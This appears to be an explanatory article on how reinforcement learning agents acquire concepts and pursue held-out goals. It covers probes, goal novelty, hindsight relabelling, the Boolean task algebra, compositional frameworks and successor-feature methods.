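# Concept acquisition in open-ended and goal-conditioned reinforcement learning agents

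## What is a concept in an agent, and when is a goal new to it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. Researchers long trained each program on one task at a time, such as a single board game. They now also train one program on many tasks, or let it explore a simulated world without a fixed task, and then give it a goal that was not part of its training. How well the program copes with the new goal depends partly on its *concepts*, which are the distinctions among situations that it represents and uses to choose actions. For example, a person who can already tell purple from yellow can follow a new instruction about purple things without first having to learn the difference. Research on concept acquisition examines how programs acquire such distinctions and whether the distinctions carry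 over to new goals.

### Agents, policies and goals

An *agent* is a program that chooses actions, and its *environment* is everything it acts on. The environment's *state* is its full situation at a given moment. The agent often receives only an *observation*, such as a camera image, which can leave part of the state hidden. When the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state and a *reward function* returns a number. Training changes the agent to increase the total of these numbers, usually with later rewards counting for less. The quantity to maximise is then r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, point out that in the traditional set-up the agent receives rewards for what it has done but has no access to the function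 that computes them.

A *policy* is the rule by which an agent picks its next action from what it has observed. In modern agents the rule is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. A *goal-conditioned policy* also takes a description of the goal as input, so one network can pursue many goals. Colas and colleagues define a goal as a pair (z, R). z is the compact description given to the network, which might encode a picture of the desired outcome, a target position in a maze, or a sentence such as "find a red object or a wooden one". R is a function that measures how far the agent has achieved the goal and supplies the reward during training.

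Some agents also have a *world model*, a learned predictor of what happens next, given the current situation and an action. An agent can use it to predict where a course of action would lead before taking it. The same model can serve many goals, because the way a cube falls does not depend on the agent's goal.

To find out what an agent can do with an unfamiliar goal, experimenters test it on *held-out* goals, which are kept out of training. In a *zero-shot* test, the agent gets no further training or practice attempts, so it must work from the description z with what it already has. *In-context adaptation* is improvement during use, through memory or notes, without any change to the weights. *Fine-tuning* is further training on the new task, which does change the weights. A fine-tuned agent may have learned the needed concept during the extra training, so its success is weak evidence about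 the concepts it had before. Zero-shot success is better evidence because the agent had no practice on the goal.

### Three tests for a concept

Suppose a room contains a purple cube, a purple sphere, a yellow cube and a yellow sphere. An agent has learned to fetch them on instructions such as "fetch something purple" and "fetch a cube". Three tests, each harder than the last, can help show whether the agent has the concept *purple*.

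The weakest test is whether a researcher can read the property from the agent's internal activity. The researcher records the network's activity while the agent looks at various objects, then trains a *probe*, a simple classifier, to tell from the recording whether the object is purple. The probe has to be simple because, with a powerful enough decoder, one could credit the raw camera image with every concept the scene supports. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, gives the retina as an example. Its signals contain the information needed to identify an object, but extracting the identity takes much more processing.

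A common choice is therefore a linear probe, which takes only a weighted sum of the activity. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) similarly assumed that concepts are encoded linearly when they searched for chess concepts in AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game. They call this a strong assumption with a surprising amount of empirical support, and accept that their search may miss concepts the network encodes nonlinearly, so a failed linear probe does not prove that a concept is absent.

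A probe can succeed even if the information it finds doesn't affect anything the agent does. The second test is to change that information in the network and watch the agent's behaviour. Suppose a researcher overwrites the activity that marks the nearest object as purple with activity that would mark it as yellow. If the agent has been told to fetch something purple and now walks past the purple cube, it was using the distinction. Baker and colleagues describe the same logic in brain research. Electrical stimulation of the fusiform face area, a region that responds to faces, makes people see face-like images, and damage to the region impairs face recognition while sparing other visual abilities.

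The two tests can give quite different results for the same network. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) compares them on a task about the logical relations between sentences, with probes run on 12,800 examples. The interventions, which swapped internal activity between examples, found only a few places where the information had a causal role, and discriminated far more sharply than the probes. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) reports a similar gap. The networks it tested met several criteria drawn from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of what concepts must be, but failed the ones about causality.

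The third test is whether the agent can reuse the concept for a goal that the concept was not learned for. Consider a second agent trained only on the instruction "fetch the purple cube". Its network may contain a single detector that responds only to purple cubes. A probe would find the detector, and an intervention would confirm that it steers the agent. But the detector would not help the agent fetch a purple sphere, because this agent never separated colour from shape. The first agent did separate them, so if it also knows how to keep away from things, it should manage "keep away from purple" without practice.

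Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning information that helps to solve a task. They use a related test, in which they transfer a candidate concept to another agent and check whether it helps there, whereas the test described here checks transfer between one agent's goals. Representing properties separately does not guarantee that a network can reuse them. Baker and colleagues cite experiments by Montero and colleagues in which networks that separated properties more cleanly did not necessarily do better on new combinations of them.

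Baker and colleagues decline to rank such criteria, arguing that different research projects need different notions of representation. But ranking them is useful for predicting behaviour under a new goal, because only the third test involves a change of goal.

An agent's *ontology* is the set of all the concepts it uses to represent its world. The first agent's ontology contains two colours, two shapes, and whatever concepts it needs for walking and grasping. If two situations agree on every concept in the ontology, the agent treats them as the same when choosing what to do. Further training can change the ontology, which raises the separate problem of what happens to a goal defined in the old concepts.

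### Four ways a goal can be new

Suppose the first agent is told to fetch an object that is either purple or a cube, but not both. The purple sphere and the yellow cube are right answers, while the purple cube is wrong because it is both and the yellow sphere because it is neither. Every part of this goal is familiar and only the arrangement is unfamiliar, so it is a *new combination*. The goal can still be hard, because no single colour or shape separates the right answers from the wrong ones, and the agent needs some way to work out which objects meet exactly one of the two conditions.

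The goal "fetch the dax", where "dax" means the yellow sphere, contains a *new name*. The agent can already tell the yellow sphere from the other three objects and only needs to learn that "dax" refers to it. It can't work this out from the word itself, so someone has to show or tell it what a dax is. Showing it once may not be enough, because if a person holds up the yellow sphere and says "dax", the word could mean yellow, sphere, or yellow sphere.

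"Fetch the heavier cube" is a *new distinction* if weight never mattered in training and the agent never learned to represent it. Suppose a coin toss decides in each trial which cube is heavier. Colour and shape then carry no information about weight, so an agent that chooses by them alone will be right half the time, however well it combines them. Baker and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a rat is finding its way through a maze. The texture of the walls makes no difference to the rat until it takes up a different task, such as finding a place to climb out. A rat that had already registered the texture would have an advantage in the new task. Similarly, if a probe could already read weight from the agent's activity, say because heavy cubes had moved more slowly when the agent pushed them, the goal would be closer to a new name for an existing distinction.

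One could object that the line between combining concepts and gaining one is arbitrary. Any property visible in a camera image is some function of the pixels, and in that sense a combination of things the agent already registers. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, offer a way to draw the line, by means of a search budget. They measure a solution by its length when written in the system's existing stock of basic concepts, and count the length as infinite if the system cannot find a solution within the budget. A new concept earns its place in a family of tasks on two conditions:

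- The cost of storing the concept, plus the total length of the solutions that use it, is less than the total length of the solutions without it.
- Some tasks that were out of reach within the budget come within reach.

Taken literally, the second condition makes the first almost redundant, because a single unreachable task makes the total without the concept infinite. The budget still answers the objection, because weight may be a function of the pixels over many video frames and yet be a new distinction for an agent that could not find that function in any reasonable search.

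Cao and Yang call the difficulty of inventing and keeping new concepts the "vocabulary gap". They ask whether a model that has never encountered mathematics, on seeing five apples, seven chairs and three people, would form the concept of number by itself and keep it for later use. They conclude that no current system does this, though they base the claim on this thought experiment rather than a test. They grant that DreamCoder does a limited version of it. DreamCoder solves programming tasks and turns recurring fragments of its solutions into reusable functions, but it works within formal languages, on a fixed range of tasks, with an evaluator supplied from outside.

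The last kind of new goal is a *goal outside the interface*, which the agent's goal input cannot express. Suppose the agent accepts goals only as a single target state, in effect a picture of the room at the end, and someone wants it to visit each object an odd number of times. The room looks the same after two visits to the purple cube as after three, so no picture can specify this goal, even if the agent can count. A designer could make the goal expressible by adding a tally of visits to the state.

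Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Lauffer (2024), in *Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, argue that target states limit an agent to tasks that can be judged from the current state, while natural language is ambiguous. They propose finite automata as goals. A finite automaton works like a flow chart in which events move a marker from box to box until it reaches one that means success or failure. For the odd-visits goal, the chart needs sixteen boxes, one for each pattern of odd and even visit counts across four objects. Each visit to an object switches its count between odd and even, and the box where all four counts are odd means success.

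In later work, Yalcinkaya, Lauffer and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, update the automaton as the agent acts, so that the policy's input is always the remaining part of the task. They prove that if a learning algorithm is guaranteed to reach near-optimal behaviour in ordinary environments, it has the same kind of guarantee here, but with the number of states multiplied by the number of possible automata. This interface can express more goals than a target state can, but it is still limited to a list of events that the designer fixes in advance. If no event on the list involves weight, no automaton can express "visit the heavier cube".

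All four labels depend on the agent. "Fetch the purple sphere" combines concepts the first agent already has, but it requires a new distinction from the second agent, whose only concept was the purple cube.

### What "open-ended" means

Researchers often call the training of such agents open-ended. Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, counted more than 200 machine learning papers that used the term in 2022, but found very few attempts to define it. Under their deliberately minimal definition, an observer considers a process open-ended if, after any given time, it will eventually produce something that the observer considers new. They admit that this includes trivial cases, such as a series of goals to count to ever larger numbers. They therefore distinguish first-order problems, where all goals come from one goal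 space, from second-order problems, where the process also keeps generating new goal spaces. A goal outside the interface can arise only in a second-order problem, because in a first-order problem the agent's input can cover the single goal space from the start.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended if what it produces is both novel and learnable to an observer. It is *novel* if an observer whose knowledge stops at a given time will always find some later output harder to predict, and *learnable* if seeing a longer history always improves the observer's predictions. A television showing random noise stops being novel once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise. If someone keeps switching it to arbitrary new channels, it isn't learnable, because past channels don't help the observer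 predict the next one. The definition also allows for systems that are open-ended only for a limited time. Hughes and colleagues put DeepMind's game-playing agent AdA in this class, since its novelty levelled off after about a month of training.

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything, so they base their definition on reward. The *bit-equivalent* of a reward level is the least information about the environment that an agent needs, on average, to choose actions that earn that much. An environment is open-ended if some agent in it can keep the average bit-equivalent of its rewards growing in proportion to time. An environment with a finite set of actions cannot be open-ended, because identifying the best action never takes more than a fixed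 amount of information. Unlike the other two definitions, this one ties open-endedness to competence, but Zhu and Van Roy work it out only for bandit problems, where the agent picks an action, collects a reward and faces the same choice again. None of the three definitions mentions concepts, and an agent could satisfy the first one forever through new combinations alone.

### Goals that an agent cannot represent

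These questions matter partly because some arguments about advanced AI treat goals as freely interchangeable. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, which says that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent it is. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. The thesis is about which agents are possible, and Bostrom notes that it does not imply that it is easy in practice to give an agent a chosen goal. He adds that complex motivations place demands on memory, and that to "have" a motivation at all, an agent may need it built into its decision processes. An agent with no representation of weight does not meet that last condition for the goal "fetch the heavier cube". The thesis requires only that some equally intelligent agent could have this goal, but this agent must first acquire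 the concept of weight.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a measure of competence based on a ranking of outcomes from best to worst. The score is −log₂ of the share of all possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved, so an outcome in the top 1/2ⁿ scores n bits. In the four-object room, with one object to fetch, two of the four outcomes satisfy "exactly one of purple or cube", so success scores log₂(4/2) = 1 bit. Only one outcome satisfies "Fetch the heavier cube", so success scores 2 bits. An agent that weighs both cubes scores 2 bits, and so does an agent that always fetches the purple cube, on any trial where the purple cube is heavier.

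Repeated trials would distinguish the two agents by their results, but the score does not measure how either of them represents the goal. Yudkowsky discusses how an observer might infer a mind's ranking of outcomes from its behaviour, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such proposals, starts from a preference ordering or a utility function over outcomes. Both assume that the ranking already exists, whereas a trained agent has to reconstruct it from a goal description, using the concepts it has.

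## How can an agent trained on many goals pursue one it has not seen?

A user can give a goal-conditioned policy a goal description that was not in its training. How well the agent pursues that goal depends on how training linked descriptions to behaviour. The basic methods work when the new goal is similar to familiar ones. Other methods try to build new goals from familiar parts.

### Goals and their values

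Training starts from a *goal space* G, the set of all goals that the agent can receive. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ACDC*, set out the usual formal scheme for robot arms. A function m turns each state s into m(s), the goal which that state achieves. If a robot has to push a cube along a wall, G could be all positions along the wall. The function m would then ignore the robot's joint angles and everything else in the state, and return only the cube's position. The reward for pursuing goal g is

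r = 0 if ‖m(s′) − g‖ ≤ ε, and −1 otherwise,

where s′ is the state after the action and ε is a tolerance, such as 10 cm. This reward is *sparse*, because the agent gets the same −1 for a near miss as for a wild one.

In 2015 Schaul and colleagues proposed learning a *universal value function* V(s, g), which estimates the total future reward of an agent that starts in state s and pursues goal g. With the reward above and no discounting, V(s, g) is minus the number of future steps that end away from the goal, so it roughly measures how far away the goal is. A related function, Q(s, a, g), gives the value of taking action a first, and the agent picks the action with the highest Q for its current goal. A single network can estimate the values for all goals because it takes both s and g as inputs.

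Neural networks usually give similar outputs for similar inputs, so a network that has learned to push the cube to 2.9 m and 3.1 m will probably manage 3.0 m as well. But this only works where similar descriptions call for similar behaviour. Two points on either side of a maze wall have almost the same coordinates, yet the routes to them may start in opposite directions. The method therefore assumes that the designer has described G so that nearby goals call for similar behaviour, and that the training program can compute the reward for any goal.

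### Learning from missed goals

An untrained robot rarely pushes the cube to the right place, so it sees almost nothing but −1. Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced *hindsight experience replay* in 2017 to deal with this problem. Suppose someone asks the robot to push the cube to the 5 m mark, and in three steps it gets only as far as 3 m. Hindsight replay keeps a second copy of this trajectory in which the goal is 3 m. The states and actions stay the same, and the program works out the rewards again:

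| Step | Cube moves | Reward if the goal is 5 m | Reward if the goal is 3 m | Value of this push for the 3 m goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 m → 1 m | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | 1 m → 2 m | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 m → 3 m | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The value of an action is its reward plus the value of the best action in the next state, so learning works backwards through the table. The third push completes the relabelled task and has value 0. The second push has value −1 + 0 = −1, and the first has −1 + (−1) = −2. The robot has now learned something about reaching 3 m, although it was never given that goal. As its pushes get longer, the relabelled goals move outwards, and the network doesn't have to extrapolate as far to 5 m.

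The second copy is valid because the goal doesn't affect the physics, so the cube would have moved the same way whatever the robot was trying to do. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) lists two assumptions about goals behind hindsight replay. Each goal must be something that the agent either achieves or doesn't, and there must be a function, here m, that returns the one goal each state achieves. Relabelling can therefore produce only goals that m can return. If m returns the cube's position, relabelling will never give the robot practice at a goal about the cube's weight.

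### Learning what is likely to follow

Contrastive reinforcement learning, which Eysenbach and colleagues proposed in 2022, replaces distance to the goal with the likelihood of getting there. The training program picks a state s and the action a that the agent took in it. It then picks a state g⁺ that came later in the same trajectory, usually not much later, and mixes it with states drawn at random from all the data. The network gives each candidate gᵢ a score f(s, a, gᵢ), and training reduces the loss

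−log [ exp f(s, a, g⁺) / Σᵢ exp f(s, a, gᵢ) ].

With four candidates and equal scores, the loss is log 4, or about 1.39. It falls towards 0 as the true later state's score rises above the others. The score comes to reflect how much more often a state follows this action than it appears overall. Suppose the sphere's corner of a room makes up 10% of all the data, 20% of what follows a left turn and 5% of what follows a right turn. The ratios are 2 and 0.5, so an agent with that corner as its goal turns left. Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026) state in *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* that if the agent earns reward only at the goal state, the ordinary value of an action is proportional to the discounted probability that the goal state follows it.

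This method generalises to goal states that tend to follow from the same situations as familiar ones. This is an advantage in the maze, where points on opposite sides of a wall rarely follow from the same situation, so the network can learn to treat them differently. However, the method assumes that every goal is a state. Matthews and colleagues point out that it does not naturally handle a goal that many states satisfy, such as washing the dishes, or a state that satisfies several goals at once.

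### Combining values with logic

Closeness is little help with the goal "exactly one of purple or cube" in the four-object room, because the two right answers, the purple sphere and the yellow cube, share neither color nor shape. Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning*, show how an agent can achieve such goals without further training, by doing arithmetic on values it already has. Their method combines tasks with "and", "or" and "not", whereas other methods write each reward as a weighted sum of learned features.

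The room has four end states, one for each object the agent can fetch, and a task defines which end states give a reward. An ordinary value function only reflects the nearest acceptable object, so it doesn't contain enough information to combine tasks. If the nearest purple object is the sphere, the value function for "purple" may contain nothing about how to reach the purple cube. The agent therefore learns an *extended* value function, which has a separate value for heading to each object. During training, it gets a large penalty if it heads for one object and ends up with another.

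Suppose an agent gets a reward of −0.1 for each step, 2 for reaching the right object and 0 for reaching a wrong one. For the task "purple", going to the purple sphere four steps away has a value of 2 − 0.4 = 1.6, and going to the yellow cube six steps away has a value of 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. The agent learns the "purple" and "cube" columns below and computes the others.

| Object | Steps | Purple | Cube | Purple or cube | Both | Not both | Exactly one |
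|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purple cube | 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Purple sphere | 4 | 1.6 | −0.4 | 1.6 | −0.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Yellow cube | 6 | −0.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 | −0.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Yellow sphere | 8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 1.2 | −0.8 |

"Or" takes the larger of two values in each row and "and" takes the smaller. "Not" requires two more learned value functions, one for a task in which every object is rewarded and one for a task in which none is. The value of "not X" is the sum of these two minus the value of X. For the purple cube, "not both" is therefore 1.8 + (−0.2) − 1.8 = −0.2. "Exactly one" means "purple or cube" and "not both", so it takes the smaller of those two columns. The purple sphere has the highest resulting value, 1.6, so the agent fetches it. It is the nearer of the two correct objects.

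Every selection from the four objects corresponds to some formula in "purple" and "cube", so the agent can solve all 2⁴ = 16 tasks. Nangue Tasse and colleagues applied the same method to a grid of four rooms, with "top" and "left" as the base tasks. They also tried it in a video game with six objects, where the agent saw only images. After learning to collect blue objects and to collect squares, the agent could collect objects that were blue or square but not both.

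The proof that the combined values are optimal makes several assumptions:

- All tasks share the same states, actions and physics.
- Every action has a certain outcome.
- Tasks differ only in what the end states pay.
- For the full set of logical laws to hold, each end state must pay one of just two amounts.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that breaking these assumptions did little harm in their experiments. But Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, prove that the scheme can fail badly when actions have random outcomes. In some such worlds, every non-empty set of end states has a different best action, which for four objects means 15 different actions. The scheme would fail, for instance, with a trapdoor that drops the agent beside either the purple sphere or the yellow cube, with equal probability and no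 way back. Either object satisfies "exactly one", so the trapdoor is a perfect route for that task. But the separate value for each object includes a 50% risk of the large penalty, so an agent following the combined values avoids the trapdoor. In a grid world with 16 goals, Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof made moves go astray with a probability of up to one half, and the combined policies fell further short of the optimum as this probability rose.

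Each row of the table contains only two different numbers, one for when the object is wanted and one for when it isn't. The agent had already learned both before it combined anything, because they appear in the "every object pays" and "no object pays" functions. When actions have deterministic outcomes, those two functions are enough to construct the values for every task by listing the wanted objects and picking the matching number for each object. The base tasks "purple" and "cube" are therefore redundant. In the paper's experiments, agents that learned extra base tasks did no better in the end.

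Solving all 16 tasks is therefore weak evidence that the agent has the concepts *purple* and *cube*. Its values already distinguish the four end states, so any task can be specified by listing the end states it includes. If two cubes differed in weight and the end states did not record the difference, no formula could pick out the heavier one, and the agent could not pursue it as a goal.

### Composing goals in words

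The algebra also needs someone to translate a goal into a formula. IMAGINE, from *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (2020), composes its goals in language instead. At the end of each episode, a simulated partner describes in sentences what the agent has achieved. The agent adds these sentences to its list of known goals and stores them with the final state. From these examples it learns its own reward function, which predicts whether a state satisfies a sentence.

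The agent then makes up new sentences from the known ones. Having heard "fetch the purple cube" and "push the yellow sphere", it could set itself the goal "push the purple cube". It practises known and imagined goals and applies hindsight relabelling to both. The learned reward function therefore has to score imagined goals for which the partner may never have given an example. If it rewards the wrong outcome, the agent practises the wrong thing. Because the agent builds imagined goals from sentences the partner has used, they are new combinations rather than new distinctions. Once the agent has practised an imagined goal, success on it is no longer zero-shot.

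### Larger goal sets, bigger problems and longer routes

Hindsight replay usually relabels each piece of experience with one goal or a handful. Matthews and colleagues train on every goal at once. Their network takes in only the state and outputs a value for every action-goal pair, so one pass updates them all. They tested it in Craftax, a survival game that generates a new world for each episode, with 512 goals such as standing next to a tree, holding exactly five pieces of wood or reaching a certain dungeon level. Training was 34% slower than learning about one goal at a time, but 264 times faster than relabelling everything with each goal in turn.

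The all-goals network did well on hard goals but was often worse than ordinary methods on easy ones, probably because it has to produce answers for 512 goals when the agent needs only one. Matthews and colleagues therefore used it as a teacher for an ordinary goal-conditioned network, and on the full game the combination beat all the other methods. After a billion steps, one version made a stone pickaxe in 87% of attempts and got a single piece of coal in 57%, but it never made an iron pickaxe.

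The agents trained on all 512 goals, so these figures measure how well they learned familiar goals. The teacher has no output for a 513th goal, so a designer would have to add one. The student takes the goal as an input, which Matthews and colleagues say helps it generalise between goals, but they did not test it on held-out ones. They did find that agents got better at making a stone pickaxe when they trained on more goals, apparently because some of the other goals served as stepping stones.

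Ståhlberg and Geffner (2025), in *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL*, tested on new goals. They write states and goals as sets of logical *atoms*, such as ON(a, b), which means that block a is on block b. The goal of stacking four blocks in order consists of three atoms: ON(b₁, b₂), ON(b₂, b₃) and ON(b₃, b₄). If the agent only gets b₂ onto b₃, standard hindsight replay would take the whole final state as the new goal, including irrelevant facts such as which blocks lie on the table. Ståhlberg and Geffner compare this with two alternatives. *Propositional* relabelling keeps only the part of the original goal that came true, here ON(b₂, b₃). *Lifted* relabelling replaces the names of the blocks with variables, so that a tower of the wrong blocks still counts as practice in building towers. Both produce small goals at first and larger ones as the agent improves.

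The agents trained on problems with 2 to 14 blocks and were tested on problems with 20 to 50. The other kinds of problem had similar gaps in size between training and test. Out of 1,500 test problems, the agents solved 82.4% after propositional relabelling, 78.6% after lifted relabelling and 51.0% after standard relabelling. LAMA, a conventional planning program that searches for a solution to each problem, solved 80.8%. The agents' scores on each kind of problem come from the best of ten training runs, which Ståhlberg and Geffner chose by performance on a separate validation set.

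Some of the failures came from the relabelling itself. In one kind of problem, the agent makes sandwiches for children, some of whom can't eat gluten. If it wastes the gluten-free ingredients, it can no longer finish, but relabelling still records a success because it has fed some of the children. The training data then contain nothing about how to avoid this dead end. In a maze, the goal is a single atom, so propositional relabelling can't replace it with a smaller part, and it produced no successful trajectory in 120 hours of training. Agents trained with lifted relabelling consistently solved all the test mazes.

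These are good results on new combinations, since the test goals are much larger than any in training. But the network needs the full list of relations before training starts, so nobody could later give it a goal that uses a new relation, such as HEAVIER(a, b).

Lawson and colleagues study agents that learn only from recordings and must join pieces of them together. Suppose one recording goes from A to B and another from B to C. Hindsight relabelling takes its goals from later in the same recording, so the agent never trains at A with C as its goal. To supply such goals, they train a generative model to produce states that could follow from the current one. In the basic version, the training target is the next recorded state with probability 1 − γ, and otherwise a sample from the model's own predictions at that next state. The predictions at A therefore come to include those at B, including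 C. The policy then learns to imitate the action recorded at A when its goal is C. Half of its training goals come from the generative model and half from the recordings.

In mazes where each recording covered at most four cells, the policy's average success on longer routes rose from 31% to 79%. In the largest maze, it rose from 0% to 54%. Contrastive reinforcement learning averaged 4% on these mazes because it also learns from later states of single recordings. When the agent saw only images, success rose from 29% to 56%, although an older method called HIQL reached 69%. Success rose from 13% to 52% on robot arm tests that required several actions in a row, where each recording showed a single action, such as moving one cube or pressing one button.

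The tests were zero-shot, so this is direct evidence that training can teach an agent to combine familiar stretches of behaviour in new ways. But every goal is still a state, and the policy never had to identify a property that was missing from its description of states.

### Do open-ended agents need primitives and a grammar?

Momennejad and Raileanu (2026) argue in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* that research on open-ended agents lacks a theory of such recombination. They propose that an open-ended agent needs a finite set P of *primitives* and a set C of *operators* that combine them. Primitives include representations, such as objects and relations, and small computations, such as comparing two things or finding the nearest one. Operators include sequencing, branching and recursion, and the rules for using them form a grammar. The *closure* L(P, C) is everything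 the agent can build from the primitives by applying the operators repeatedly. A few primitives and a recursive operator can generate endlessly many solutions, just as 0 and "add one" generate all the natural numbers.

Momennejad and Raileanu also want P and C to be as small as possible, because an agent could otherwise fill its library with fragments that each work only once. They find existing systems wanting by this standard:

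- DeepMind's XLand agents learned from a vast range of generated games, with goals written in a small formal language. Momennejad and Raileanu regard their generalisation as statistical rather than compositional.
- AdA, in their view, adapts by testing hypotheses about the current task, without recombining primitives.
- Voyager, a Minecraft agent that stores its skills as programs, has no guarantee that its library is minimal.

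They instead propose training a network to predict the next primitive in a solution. They suggest measuring how often the same primitives recur across different families of tasks, and whether an agent can handle deeper combinations than it saw in training. They expect some readers to object that composition will emerge by itself from larger models or richer rewards, and reply that these improve raw performance but don't by themselves give agents the interpretability and efficient learning they need to adapt safely where data are scarce.

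Ståhlberg and Geffner's results fit this argument best. Their agents work with an explicit set of relations, and the step from 14 blocks to 50 is close to the depth test that Momennejad and Raileanu propose. However, the designers supplied the relations, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent can acquire its own primitives. Lawson and colleagues' results count against the argument. Their policy is an ordinary network with no library and no pressure towards a minimal one, yet changing its training goals more than doubled its success in the mazes. It arguably learned the operator "and then" without anyone building it in.

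In the Boolean task algebra, an infinite closure can contain very few different goals. "Purple", "cube" and the three logical operators generate infinitely many formulas, but these pick out only 16 tasks, because most of the formulas are equivalent to shorter ones. Adding a third independent yes-or-no property, such as *heavy*, would raise the number to 2⁸ = 256, but combining the first two further would add no tasks. Momennejad and Raileanu accept that a closure must be useful as well as large. Choosing the primitives is therefore the hard part, and Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof's result makes that choice harder to check, because an agent can behave exactly as if it were combining "purple" and "cube" while only looking up a list of objects.

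Momennejad and Raileanu suggest two ways for an agent to gain primitives. It can combine a recurring sequence of primitives into one new primitive. This shortens solutions, which could bring some goals within the kind of search budget that Cao and Yang describe, but everything built from the new primitive was already in the closure. The agent can also invent variants of its world, with different physics or rewards, and practise in them. But if it builds these variants from what it already represents, an agent with no concept of weight will not invent a world in which weight matters.

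## Can one learned representation serve every reward function?

In *zero-shot reinforcement learning*, an agent first trains on recorded situations and actions, with no information about its future tasks. A user then gives it a reward function, either as a formula or as a sample of states labelled with their rewards, and the agent has to act well straight away. A reward function can express much more than a target state, because it assigns a number to every state. For example, it could give a reward of 1 whenever the agent holds something purple, or reward a robot in proportion to its speed.

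*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) excludes fine-tuning and planning from its definition of zero-shot reinforcement learning, because both can produce behaviour that the agent did not store during training. In the strictest case, the agent converts the reward function into a short list of numbers, the *task vector*, which its policy takes as an input. Researchers call such agents *behavioural foundation models*. They can do well when their training data is large and varied. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) reports that earlier agents' scores on unseen tasks were about 80% of those achieved by leading agents trained on each task separately.

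### Successor features

Barreto and colleagues proposed *successor features* in 2017. The method describes each state s by a list of d numbers called features, φ(s), and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

r(s) = φ(s)·w = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_dφ_d(s).

The weights w then describe the goal. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, follows some policy afterwards, and passes through states s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. The value of the action is the expected discounted reward:

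Q(s, a) = E[r(s₁) + γr(s₂) + γ²r(s₃) + …]
= E[φ(s₁) + γφ(s₂) + γ²φ(s₃) + …]·w
= ψ(s, a)·w.

The weights can move outside the brackets because they are the same at every step. The expression left inside, ψ(s, a), lists the successor features, the expected discounted totals of each feature. They don't depend on any reward, so the agent can learn them in advance. For a new w, the agent only has to multiply and add.

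In the four-object room, the episode ends when the agent picks up an object. Let the features at that step be (1, p, c), where p is +1 for purple and −1 for yellow, and c is +1 for a cube and −1 for a sphere. All three features are 0 at every earlier step. With γ = 0.9, a policy that picks up the purple sphere at its third step has ψ = 0.81 × (1, 1, −1). The goal "purple" gives a reward of (1 + p)/2 at pickup, so w = (½, ½, 0) and the policy's value is 0.81. For the goal "cube", w = (½, 0, ½) and the same policy has a value of 0.

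This calculation only evaluates a policy that the agent already has. To find a good policy for a new goal, the agent can store ψ for several policies and always take the action with the highest value under any of them. The resulting policy is at least as good as the best stored one. Universal successor features replace the stored set with a single network, which takes w as an input and is trained on many random values of w to learn ψ for the policy that is best for each.

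### Forward-backward representations

Successor features usually need a separate method for choosing φ. *Forward-backward representations*, which Touati and Ollivier proposed in 2021, learn everything together. They are based on long-run visits. Let M(s, a, s′) be the expected number of visits to state s′ after the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy, with later visits counting for less. The value of the action is the sum of M(s, a, s′) r(s′) over all states s′. A full table of M would be enormous, so the method trains two networks, F and B, which each output d numbers, to satisfy

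M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s′) ρ(s′),

where ρ(s′) is the share of s′ in the training data and z is the policy's task vector. Putting this into the sum gives

Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z)·[Σ ρ(s′) B(s′) r(s′)].

The part in square brackets doesn't depend on the action. It is the task vector z for the reward r, defined as the average of B(s′)r(s′) over the data, and the agent can estimate it from a sample of states labelled with their rewards. During training, the policy for each z learns to pick the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z, so the agent already has a policy to use when it receives a reward function and computes z.

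The two methods are closely related. F plays the role of the successor features ψ, and B, after rescaling, plays the role of φ (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026, *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*).

### Rewards outside the feature span

The *feature span* is the set of all reward functions that can be written as a weighted sum of the agent's features φ(s). The guarantee of near-optimal behaviour covers only these rewards. For any other reward, the agent normally uses least squares to find the task vector w that minimises the average of (r(s) − φ(s)·w)², which makes w in effect a linear probe for the reward. The agent then pursues the closest fit, φ(s)·w, instead of the reward it received.

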